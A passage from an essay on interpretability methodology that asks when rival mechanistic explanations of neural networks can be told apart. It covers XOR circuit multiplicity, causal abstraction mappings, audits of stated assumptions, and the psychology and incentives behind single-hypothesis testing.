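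The researchers couldn't run the control for gender agreement because there was no suitable alternative to "he" and "she" across the languages. So the experiment rules out the rival explanation for one construction, gives weak evidence against it for another, and doesn't test it for the third.

Boguraev and colleagues also have an indirect argument that covers all three. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar at every sentence position they analysed, and they argue that a direction which only translated words would not produce this gradient. But similar languages also tend to have similar words. They report that in their data, grammatical similarity goes together with shared tokens and with the proportion of cognates (words with a common origin, such as English "is" and German "ist"). A translation mechanism could easily work better between such languages, so both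 hypotheses predict the gradient. Transfer between languages with different scripts is harder to explain by shared tokens, but translation could still explain it because it can also work between scripts.

The direction might instead represent the meaning of the subject rather than its grammar, a rival explanation that the controls don't address. In every language, the word for "men" refers to more than one person, and "Mary" usually refers to a woman. A model that stored "more than one" or "female" in a form shared across languages would show the same transfer, including transfer to "has" and "have", even if each language then used its own mechanism to choose the verb or pronoun. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. A researcher could separate number as meaning from number as grammar by using words for which the two differ, such as English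 "scissors", which takes "are" even when there is only one pair.

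## What if several incompatible explanations pass every test?

Strong inference assumes that some experiment can separate the remaining rival explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. Méloux and colleagues similarly asked whether the usual tests in interpretability could single out one mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations.

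### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The main task was XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to include the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that turn the inputs into the output, and the neurons that carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies. In the first, which starts with location, they listed the subsets of neurons and connections, deleted everything outside each subset, and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for every way to assign gates to the neurons that matched their activations. In the second, which starts with the algorithm, they wrote down formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that passed every interchange intervention.

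| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Valid interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect interchange score | 2 | 4 |

In the first network, the two algorithms fitted the activations in 159 different ways. Neither strategy led to a single answer, though the interchange test rejected 52 of the 56 algorithms in the second network.

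The largest totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing, and two explanations count separately even if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. But when four different algorithms pass every test, we still can't tell which one the network uses.

### Two of the explanations, worked by hand

One circuit in the second network has four neurons between the inputs and the output, and 24 valid interpretations. Call the neurons P, Q, R and S. In the first interpretation on Méloux and colleagues' list:

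- P is 1 unless both inputs are 1.
- Q is 1 only if both inputs are 0.
- R is 1 if P is 0 or Q is 1, which happens when the inputs are equal.
- S is 1 if P or Q is 1, which happens unless both inputs are 1.
- The output is the opposite of R.

The second interpretation is the same except for the last step, where the output is 1 only if S is 1 *and* R is 0.

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Output, first account | Output, second account |
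|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, with S copied from 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two accounts agree on all four inputs, including the value of every neuron. They disagree only when R and S are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher can tell them apart by creating that state with one interchange intervention, as in the last row, and checking whether the output stays at 1. Both accounts passed every test that Méloux and colleagues applied, but the search that started with circuits did not include this one, because its criteria covered only ordinary inputs.

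Another of the 24 interpretations uses the same formula as the first but swaps the roles of P and Q. This is possible because P's activation has three levels: it is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. If the researcher treats activations above −0.003 as 1, P is 1 unless both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.321, P is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Q also has three levels. Both neurons seem to count how many inputs are 1, so either yes-or-no label merges two of the three counts. Further tests might rule out both labels, and the researcher would then need better variables, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT.

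### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five and found that larger networks had more explanations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect way of placing an algorithm. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

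Giving a network more to do had the opposite effect. When networks of the same size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Spare capacity probably explains both results, because a network with more neurons than it needs can do a simple task in many ways. Language models are far larger but also do far more, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

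Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in its last few layers alone.

### The same problem in language models

In a language model, researchers can still check every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba in this example). In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one (Scar).

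Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer. For many of the questions whose answer the full group changed, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

These subsets may be parts of one mechanism rather than incompatible explanations. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so the answer changes whenever enough of them push in the same direction. If the subsets are parts of one mechanism, it makes more sense to ask how much each neuron contributes than which subset is the real one.

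Studies also seem to differ on whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that varying the input produced circuits with different structures in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but these were functionally interchangeable members of one family. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to measure whether one can replace the other.

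### Different networks with the same behaviour

So far the incompatible explanations have been of a single network. Separate networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Each network may then have one right explanation, with none that fits them all.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, for example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to read a string of binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, a difference nobody could have learned from the outputs.

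They did the same for attention heads on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, differing from each other only in their random starting point, needed two each. These numbers are far below the 26 heads in the published circuit because they count only the heads that carry the answer, not those that work it out.

This result also shows that a precise question can have a unique answer in a language model. There are 10,296 possible pairs among 144 heads, and in each of the five models exactly one pair was enough. But the answer depends on the threshold for success. At a threshold of 95%, some of the models needed three heads.

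### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, a linear mapping, to match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. The method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction to linear mappings, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

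The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs have to be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and each possible output must result from some setting of that layer's activations. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

An unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. For example, a network for XOR might store a single number in its hidden layer: 0.1 for input (0, 0), 0.9 for (0, 1), 0.8 for (1, 0), and 0.2 for (1, 1). Its last layer outputs 1 if the number is above 0.5. A researcher claims that the hidden layer stores the first digit as a separate variable, which the network later compares with the second digit.

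The mapping can translate 0.9 as "first digit 0, from the input 0, 1". An interchange intervention then replaces the first digit with a 1 from another input. The new label is "first digit 1, from the input 0, 1", which no real input has. According to the algorithm, both digits are now 1, so the output should be 0. The mapping can translate the new label into any number that isn't already taken, so it can use 0.3, which makes the network output 0 as predicted. The claim passes, but it would also have passed with any other variable, because the mapping can always supply a suitable number.

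Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on real networks. For the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The mappings scored perfectly even on language models with random parameters. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

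The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but a search may not find it. On another task, alignment with an algorithm that copied its first input stayed near 50% with every type of mapping, probably because even the flexible mapping was too small.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's score stayed low at first and rose roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, so a failure could mean that the variable is absent or that the network stores it nonlinearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

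Testing the mapping on new content is a second safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned mapping scored poorly, so a researcher can reject an alignment that holds only for the names used to find it. The two safeguards together still don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues used much simpler mappings, and several algorithms still passed.

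### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it. Defenders of distributed alignment search had made a similar argument when Makelov and colleagues criticised the method. The reply is reasonable as long as the surviving explanations agree about the effects of whatever someone wants to do with the network. In the XOR example, the first account implies that deleting S is harmless, while the second implies that the network would then always output 0. Someone who wanted to shrink the network would need to know which account is right.

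Another reply is to require an explanation to meet several criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity alone could not single out one explanation, and they point to the framework of Vilas and colleagues, which combines different kinds of evidence. They also suggest that researchers should justify causally whatever an explanation leaves out. This would settle the XOR example, because S has no role in the output in the first account.

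However, more criteria help only if they rule out different rival explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and for new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they were probably supplying a constant signal that the model needs but that carries no information about any particular capital. All the earlier checks were consistent with this explanation too.

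In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that every network that generalises contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, stated in terms of the structures it has learned. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate values in a researcher's explanation match the network's activations, layer by layer. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only outputs, and it gives researchers a way to compare rival explanations. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), discusses further reasons for choosing one explanation over another.

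Explanatory faithfulness would help with part of the XOR example, because an account in which P counts the inputs that are on could predict P's activation more closely than either yes-or-no label. But the measure wouldn't separate the two accounts of the output, since they assign the same value to every neuron on every ordinary input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it over a distribution of inputs, so a researcher would still need an intervention to choose between the two accounts.

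They also argue that the idealised explanation is unique, using an argument from the philosophy of science: a theory that makes many accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. They apply this first to networks, then to explanations of networks. I think it gives some reason to believe a successful explanation, but not to believe that it is the only one. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, thousands of interpretations matched the activations perfectly, and most of them must have been wrong about something.

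Those networks had only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation had few chances to fail. The argument is stronger for an explanation that correctly predicts many new results in a larger network, but Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives applies there too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and the precision needed. So even if there is one idealised explanation to aim at, there can be several good ways to describe it.

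### Two levels or two rivals?

Some explanations seem incompatible only because they describe a mechanism at different levels of detail. One might give the general algorithm and another how particular neurons carry it out, as when McCracken and colleagues treated the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of the same method. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by fixing the type of explanation in advance, so different levels of description can't account for their results.

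The level of description also affects how stable an explanation looks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole components were consistent but much the same for unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but not consistent. A researcher could therefore get consistent circuits by choosing a coarse description, without learning much about the task.

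A researcher can find out whether two accounts are incompatible or are two levels of one explanation by translating the coarse account into the terms of the detailed one and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ for any intervention, at least one of the accounts is wrong.

### Rivals that differ somewhere and rivals that differ nowhere

He and colleagues make this distinction mathematically. They start with a claim about a network and consider every mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance, D, is the amount of evidence that an average trial provides against the closest of these mechanisms, if the researcher uses the best combination of the available experiments. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most α, a researcher who is certain to reach a verdict needs on average at least

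ln(1/α) / D

trials. With an error rate of 5% and a D of 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The distance D depends on what the researcher can observe. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. If the researcher can only set the input and read the output after a fixed delay, D is zero. If the researcher can also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

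When several explanations have passed every test so far, it therefore helps to ask where they differ:

| Where the rivals differ | Example | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| On an untested input | Dropping repeated names, or counting names and favouring the rarer one | A sentence with "Mary" twice and "John" three times, for which only counting favours "Mary" |
| Only inside the network | A network with loops, or a chain with the same outputs | Recording an internal unit |
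| Only under an intervention | The two accounts of the XOR output | Copying S from another run |
| Nowhere | The same account with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged throughout | Nothing |

Researchers who have a network's parameters can run any of these tests, so they can eventually distinguish between most competing explanations. In a large model, the practical obstacle is that there are so many possible interventions, and often nobody will have worked out which one to try. An outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will be unable to detect some real differences between mechanisms, however many inputs they try.

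If two explanations agree about every input, every recording and every intervention, no experiment can decide between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether only one of such a pair can be true. For a neural network, it makes sense to treat such explanations as one and use whichever version is more convenient.

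A researcher who can't yet tell which explanation is right can still report what they have in common. In all 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit, one first-layer neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and the other is 1 only when both inputs are 0. If one of the 24 is correct, the first layer distinguishes between inputs that are both 1, both 0, and mixed, whichever neuron detects which case.

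## Why do many studies still test only one hypothesis?

When a rival explanation of a network survives, it is often because nobody has tested it. Critics blame causes ranging from human psychology to the way conferences choose papers, and some of these causes have much better evidence than others. The size of the problem is also uncertain.

### What the audits counted

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, if patching a component changes the output, concluding that the network normally uses that component requires assuming that the patch didn't open a route that is otherwise idle.

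None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Three had a partial falsifiability test, but none had what Lin and Liu count as a full one. In eight papers, a score such as faithfulness wholly or partly took the place of a stated assumption. In a larger audit of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated section, and 19 or 26 papers used a score in this way, depending on how they settled disagreements between their two coders.

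Lin and Liu acknowledge the limits of these figures. Only one person coded the ten papers, which were chosen deliberately, so the results can't show how common the pattern is. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and a few details such as the venue. A section on assumptions would be in the body of the paper, which the coders didn't see, so the zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The coders also disagreed a lot. They gave the same answer on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

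A more basic limit of the audit is that Lin and Liu did not count rival hypotheses. They record no falsifiability test for the indirect-object study, although its prediction about an extra sentence mentioning Mary could have failed. They record none for the Alpaca study either, although it compared four causal models. Their category seems to cover tests of a method's assumptions, not comparisons between explanations. The audit is good evidence that the ten papers left assumptions unstated, but we can't use it to estimate what share of interpretability studies test only one hypothesis.

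The same month, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) assessed more broadly whether four families of methods produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The four were sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps, and concept bottleneck models, which are networks that have to work through concepts chosen by experts. In the researchers' view, none meets all three standards, and attention maps meet none. These ratings are their own judgement, not a count of studies. They also think that causal methods come closer than heatmaps and similar pictures to the falsifiable hypotheses that Leavitt and Morcos asked for in 2020.

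One of their examples shows how a single hypothesis can look well confirmed. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender, and it chooses the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Or it might respond to men, and then its role in choosing "el" isn't evidence of bias. Every sentence that resembles the training data fits both explanations. A sentence about a man with another job would distinguish them, but a researcher who had thought of only the first explanation would have no reason to test one.

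### Counting hypotheses in ecology

Ecologists have counted hypotheses directly. In *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, Gustavo Betini, Tal Avgar and John Fryxell took 20 papers from each of five journals, spread evenly over 2001 to 2011. Their detailed breakdown gives these totals:

| What the study tested | Studies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No research hypothesis | 27 |
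| One hypothesis, with no possible alternative except "no effect" | 12 |
| One hypothesis that could have had rivals | 39 |
| Two hypotheses | 14 |
| More than two hypotheses | 8 |

By the paper's breakdown, 78 of the 100 studies tested at most one hypothesis. Of the other 22, only four tested mutually exclusive hypotheses. One sentence in the paper implies that only 71 studies tested at most one, but that figure seems to result from counting the eight studies in the last row twice.

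Betts, Hadley and colleagues (2021), in *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?*, used a stricter definition, which required several plausible explanations of the same phenomenon. Readers had at most ten minutes per article to find these in the abstract or introduction. Only 6.7% of 268 articles qualified, with no clear change between 1991 and 2015. According to *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology*, people have advocated methods with several hypotheses for at least 130 years, so further advice alone probably won't change much.

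These figures show that testing only one hypothesis is common in a field whose methods are very different from those of interpretability, so we should be wary of explanations that apply only to neural networks. The figures don't measure how often interpretability researchers compare rival hypotheses.

### Do people only look for confirmation?

The best-known psychological explanation comes from an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. Many people guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets fitted, so they became confident in their guess, but the actual rule was that the numbers increase. Nearly 80% of participants announced a wrong rule on their first attempt.

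Psychologists often took this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this behaviour is better described as a positive test strategy, meaning that people tend to test cases they expect to have the property of interest. Such a test can still disprove the hypothesis, because a case expected to have the property may turn out not to have it.

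Whether the strategy works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose a feature in a language model is active on a share *s* of all texts, and a researcher's description of it covers a share of the same size. The two overlap only partly, by a share *o*. The chance of finding a mistake is then

- (*s* − *o*) / *s* for a text that fits the description
- (*s* − *o*) / (1 − *s*) for a text that doesn't

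If *s* is 10% and *o* is 5%, a text that fits the description has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, while a text that doesn't fit has about a 6% chance. Positive tests are the better choice whenever *s* is less than 50%. Most features are active on a small share of texts, so it is often sensible to test a description on texts that should activate the feature.

The strategy fails when the hypothesis covers only some of the cases that the true rule covers, as in Wason's experiment. Every set of even numbers that goes up by two is also an increasing set, so the experimenter always answers yes. Similarly, if someone describes a feature as "doctors" when it responds to all medical staff, every text about a doctor will confirm the description. Only a text about other medical staff, such as a nurse or a paramedic, would show that it is too narrow.

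Researchers often name a feature by starting from texts on which it is active. This approach has the opposite weakness, because it can show that a description is too narrow but not that it is too broad. If a researcher labels a feature "medical staff" when it responds only to doctors, every text that activates the feature will fit the label. Using both kinds of test would catch both mistakes.

There is good experimental evidence that people tend to use a positive test strategy, but this only partly explains why many studies test one hypothesis. A positive test can still distinguish between two hypotheses that predict different results for the case tested, but a researcher can't check whether their predictions differ without having thought of both.

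### Does thinking of alternatives help?

If people test only one hypothesis because they fail to think of rivals, telling them to think of some should help. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tested this instruction and related ones in four experiments with Wason's task.

In the first experiment, people told to try to disprove their hypotheses readily did so, but were no better at finding the rule. In the second, introducing the idea of disproof only after people had developed a strong hypothesis didn't help either. In the third, people taught to consider several hypotheses at each step, as Platt had recommended, did worse.

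In the fourth experiment, people looked for two related rules, one for each kind of set, instead of looking for one rule and hearing "yes" or "no". They did much better, possibly because a set that didn't fit one rule was now an example of the other, which gave them a reason to find out what such sets had in common.

The third result fits poorly with Platt's argument, but this may be because the alternatives people think of in this task are often too similar. Examples are "even numbers that go up by two", "numbers that go up by two" and "increasing even numbers". The set 8, 10, 12 fits all three, as well as the true rule. Keeping track of more hypotheses takes effort, and it helps little if they are all too narrow in the same way.

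The fourth result suggests that a specific rival with its own examples helps more than an instruction to keep an open mind. But the two rules in that experiment were exact opposites, so people who learned about one automatically learned about the other. Rival mechanisms in a network are seldom related this way. The participants were also solving a short number puzzle, with no expert knowledge or equipment, so it's hard to say how much of this would apply to a research team.

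*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (Farris and Revlin, 1989) found that students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them. When they also had to come up with the hypotheses, they used a different kind of reasoning, which the paper calls counterfactual inference. People can evidently look for disproof, but they test an explanation differently when they also have to invent it. This fits the common experience that it is easier to find faults in someone else's theory.

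There is less direct evidence about working scientists. Betini and colleagues recount a study in which Ian Mitroff repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists while the Apollo missions were bringing back evidence about the moon. Those whom their peers considered most attached to their theories did not change their views, even when the evidence against those views was overwhelming, as Chamberlin's account of parental affection would predict. But colleagues had already picked these scientists out as stubborn, so the study doesn't show that the typical scientist behaves this way.

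### Scores that don't need a rival

Researchers can compute a measure such as faithfulness without considering a second explanation, and if the score looks high, say 87%, the study can seem finished. Eight of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit relied at least partly on scores in this way. This is consistent with the idea that scores encourage researchers to confirm a single hypothesis, but it doesn't prove it, because researchers who had only one explanation in mind would also choose a measure that requires only one.

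Neel Nanda, who helped develop the clock account of modular addition, connects the habit to machine learning more generally. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, he says that machine learning's emphasis on benchmarks and raising a number is the wrong mindset for interpretability. He also says people often make the mistake of calculating a number and deciding it is big without working out what a random guess or a shuffled version would have scored.

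Researchers can use the same score to compare several hypotheses. In the Alpaca study, the researchers calculated the interchange score for every causal model, which takes only modest extra work once the code exists.

Lin and Liu propose a different remedy, which is to make researchers disclose their assumptions. A paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
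3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one
4. for each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. discuss what would follow if the main assumptions were false

They take the idea from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome have to state the assumptions behind the claim. They don't ask interpretability researchers to adopt the economists' methods. A paper that only describes a network could avoid the requirements by not using causal language.

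For the indirect-object study, the list would have three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. Stating the second would have alerted readers to a possible rival explanation, that patching had activated a normally idle route, before later work on misleading patches drew attention to the problem.

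But this list would not have helped with every rival hypothesis. A model that counts names and one that drops repeated names could both satisfy all three assumptions. Disclosure helps researchers find artefacts and missing components, but they can disclose every assumption behind a method and still consider only one algorithm. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors may fill the section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to check that it has real content.

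### Tools and shared assumptions

Platt warned against people who have only one method or one instrument. A research group that has spent a year building sparse autoencoders will naturally ask questions that sparse autoencoders can answer. The group may never consider rival hypotheses that the tool can't represent, such as a calculation spread over many weakly active features.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, describes sparse autoencoders as the field's biggest bet and says they haven't lived up to initial expectations. He also reports that simple probes have beaten more elaborate techniques. His account shows that researchers put a great deal of work into one tool before its limits became clear, but not that anyone ignored a rival because of it. Researchers' willingness to say the tool disappointed them counts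 slightly against the idea that they were too attached to it.

Lin and Liu found differences between methods in their larger audit. Even by their stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction used a score in place of an assumption, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on misleading patches had made researchers who use patching more careful. If so, a few well-known failures can change how people use a tool. But the groups are very small, and abstracts may differ between branches of the field for other reasons.

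Assumptions that a whole field shares are harder to notice than attachment to a tool, because nobody in the field is likely to object to them. In the 2023 interview, Nanda says he is deeply convinced that models are comprehensible and that what they do is fundamentally "kind of obvious". He expects that the algorithms natural for a network will make sense to people. Someone who believes this may stop looking once they find an algorithm that makes sense. In the same interview, he names modular addition by rotation as the mechanism he is most confident is really there. Other researchers have since argued that networks of this kind mostly use the pizza algorithm instead.

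A strong assumption can also lead a researcher to a rival hypothesis that others have missed. Nanda expected Othello-GPT to store the board as directions in its activations, so he found the first results on the network odd and had a reason to look for labels other than black and white. He was testing his own favourite idea, but it competed with the published explanation. This supports J. G. Johnson's view that the community, rather than each researcher, can compare hypotheses, as long as its members prefer different ones.

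### Cost and reward

Testing more hypotheses can require a much larger experiment. Betini and colleagues describe an ecologist, Henry Wilbur, who used 64 tanks to study how pond species affect one another, with four tanks for each of 16 treatments. All the species started at the same density. To test whether starting density mattered, he would have needed three densities for each of four species, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations and, at four tanks each, 324 tanks.

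The work of running extra experiments is a much weaker excuse in interpretability, because a researcher can copy a network perfectly and intervene on it thousands of times without needing new animals. Working out what each rival hypothesis predicts can take much longer than running the test, and so can interpreting a large model by hand, but this thinking and labour doesn't multiply the way the number of ponds did in Wilbur's work.

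The other practical explanation is that researchers aren't rewarded for the extra work of testing several hypotheses. Betini and colleagues suggest that a paper with one hypothesis is easier to explain and review, while a paper with several can look confusing or undecided. They offer this as an opinion, without data on how reviewers behave.

Betts and colleagues examined whether using hypotheses brought researchers professional rewards. Articles with several alternative hypotheses were not cited more often, and the researchers who wrote them were no more likely to have a major grant. Articles with a hypothesis about a mechanism appeared in slightly more prestigious journals. Articles with several hypotheses had a similar estimated advantage, but it was not statistically significant.

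These results are uncertain because only about 18 of the 268 articles had several hypotheses. The odds that such an article had a major grant could have been anywhere from less than half to nearly three times the odds for other articles. The study also includes only published work, so it can't show whether journals reject papers with several hypotheses more often. It found no evidence of a large reward for testing rival hypotheses, but it can't rule out a penalty.

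The evidence on incentives in interpretability is mainly testimony. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) writes that aiming for conference acceptance from the start can distort people's thinking, leading them to choose questions that look good over questions that matter, or to collect the kind of evidence that reviewers like. He has supervised more than 20 papers, but he gives no examples that others could check.

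The positive test strategy has the best experimental support of these causes, and the difficulty of inventing good alternatives has some support. The evidence for scores, shared assumptions and incentives consists of examples and opinion, and the evidence for attachment to a tool is weaker still. Several of these causes probably operate together. A researcher who naturally looks for positive cases, uses a score that rates one explanation and faces a deadline has little to prompt a search for rival explanations.

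### The case for exploring first

Some researchers would say that the criticism misunderstands what a young field is doing. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, have defended qualitative research by arguing that an observation can have so much structure that it must reflect something real, even before anyone can explain or measure it. An early biologist who saw cells through a microscope didn't need a rival hypothesis to know there was something to study.

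This is a good argument for exploring networks and publishing the observations, but it is less helpful for deciding what an observed structure means. The structure may come from the data or the method rather than the network, as it can with sparse autoencoders. Even when the structure is real, researchers may describe it with the wrong variables, as they did with Othello-GPT.

Nanda's defence of exploration is more specific about when hypotheses should enter. He divides research into four stages:

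| Stage | Aim | Role of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | None needed yet |
| Exploration | Gain information quickly | Finding out which questions to ask |
| Understanding | Find evidence for and against specific hypotheses | Designing experiments that distinguish them |
| Distillation | Turn the findings into a few well-supported claims | Looking for explanations that a sceptic would raise |

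He thinks inexperienced researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the third stage when they are still in the second. They feel they should have a clear hypothesis, and worry when they don't. He advises them to run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. In his example, someone might begin by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat, and only later ask whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at one particular token.

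His standard for the third stage is close to Platt's. He writes that a great experiment "conclusively distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses", confirms a nontrivial prediction, and is practical, though he says researchers rarely reach this ideal. To design such experiments, he imagines that a hypothesis is true and works out what else would have to be true. Doing the same for each rival hypothesis would produce the rows of a prediction table.

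His account of his own habits two years earlier was more mixed. In the interview, he described three ways of working. In the first, he has a guess about what a model is doing, thinks of things that should be true if he is right, and repeatedly tries to confirm them. In the second, he gets nervous because things are going too well and tries to prove himself wrong. In the third, he is confused and explores. He said exploring had been the most productive and had led to his biggest insights.

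The first of these is single-hypothesis confirmation, at least until the second takes over. Klayman and Ha showed that this can be reasonable if the predictions are specific enough to fail. But it depends on the researcher becoming nervous in time and being able to think of another explanation for the results. Nanda recommends having more than one hypothesis, and says that someone who can think of four in five minutes is in a much stronger position than someone who can think of none. He expects most of them to be wrong, but they are still useful, partly because people with no expectations find it hard to notice when a result is surprising.

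His claim that exploration is the most productive mode rests on one successful researcher's experience, which is also the weakness of Platt's stories about molecular biology. But it fits what both Chamberlin and Jewett said about collecting observations before choosing what to test.

The defence of exploration applies better to studies that test no hypothesis than to studies that test one. A paper that only describes what was found inside a model makes a limited claim, and readers can treat it as a source of ideas. A paper that proposes a mechanism and reports only the tests it passed has moved on to Nanda's third stage without meeting the standard he sets for it. In the ecology survey, 39 studies similarly tested one hypothesis that could have had rivals. Ecologists who started from an observed pattern were no less likely to compare hypotheses. About 28% of their studies tested more than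 one, almost the same share as for studies that began with a theory.

Betts and colleagues accept that descriptive work is necessary when people know very little about a system, but they think researchers claim this too often, because someone has usually studied a similar system and proposed explanations that could apply. With a little planning, they say, researchers can often investigate both whether a pattern exists and why in the same study. In interpretability, whether earlier explanations are available depends on the problem. Researchers studying few-shot learning can start with induction heads and function vectors as rival explanations, while those who find a new kind of behaviour in a new model may have nothing comparable to start from.

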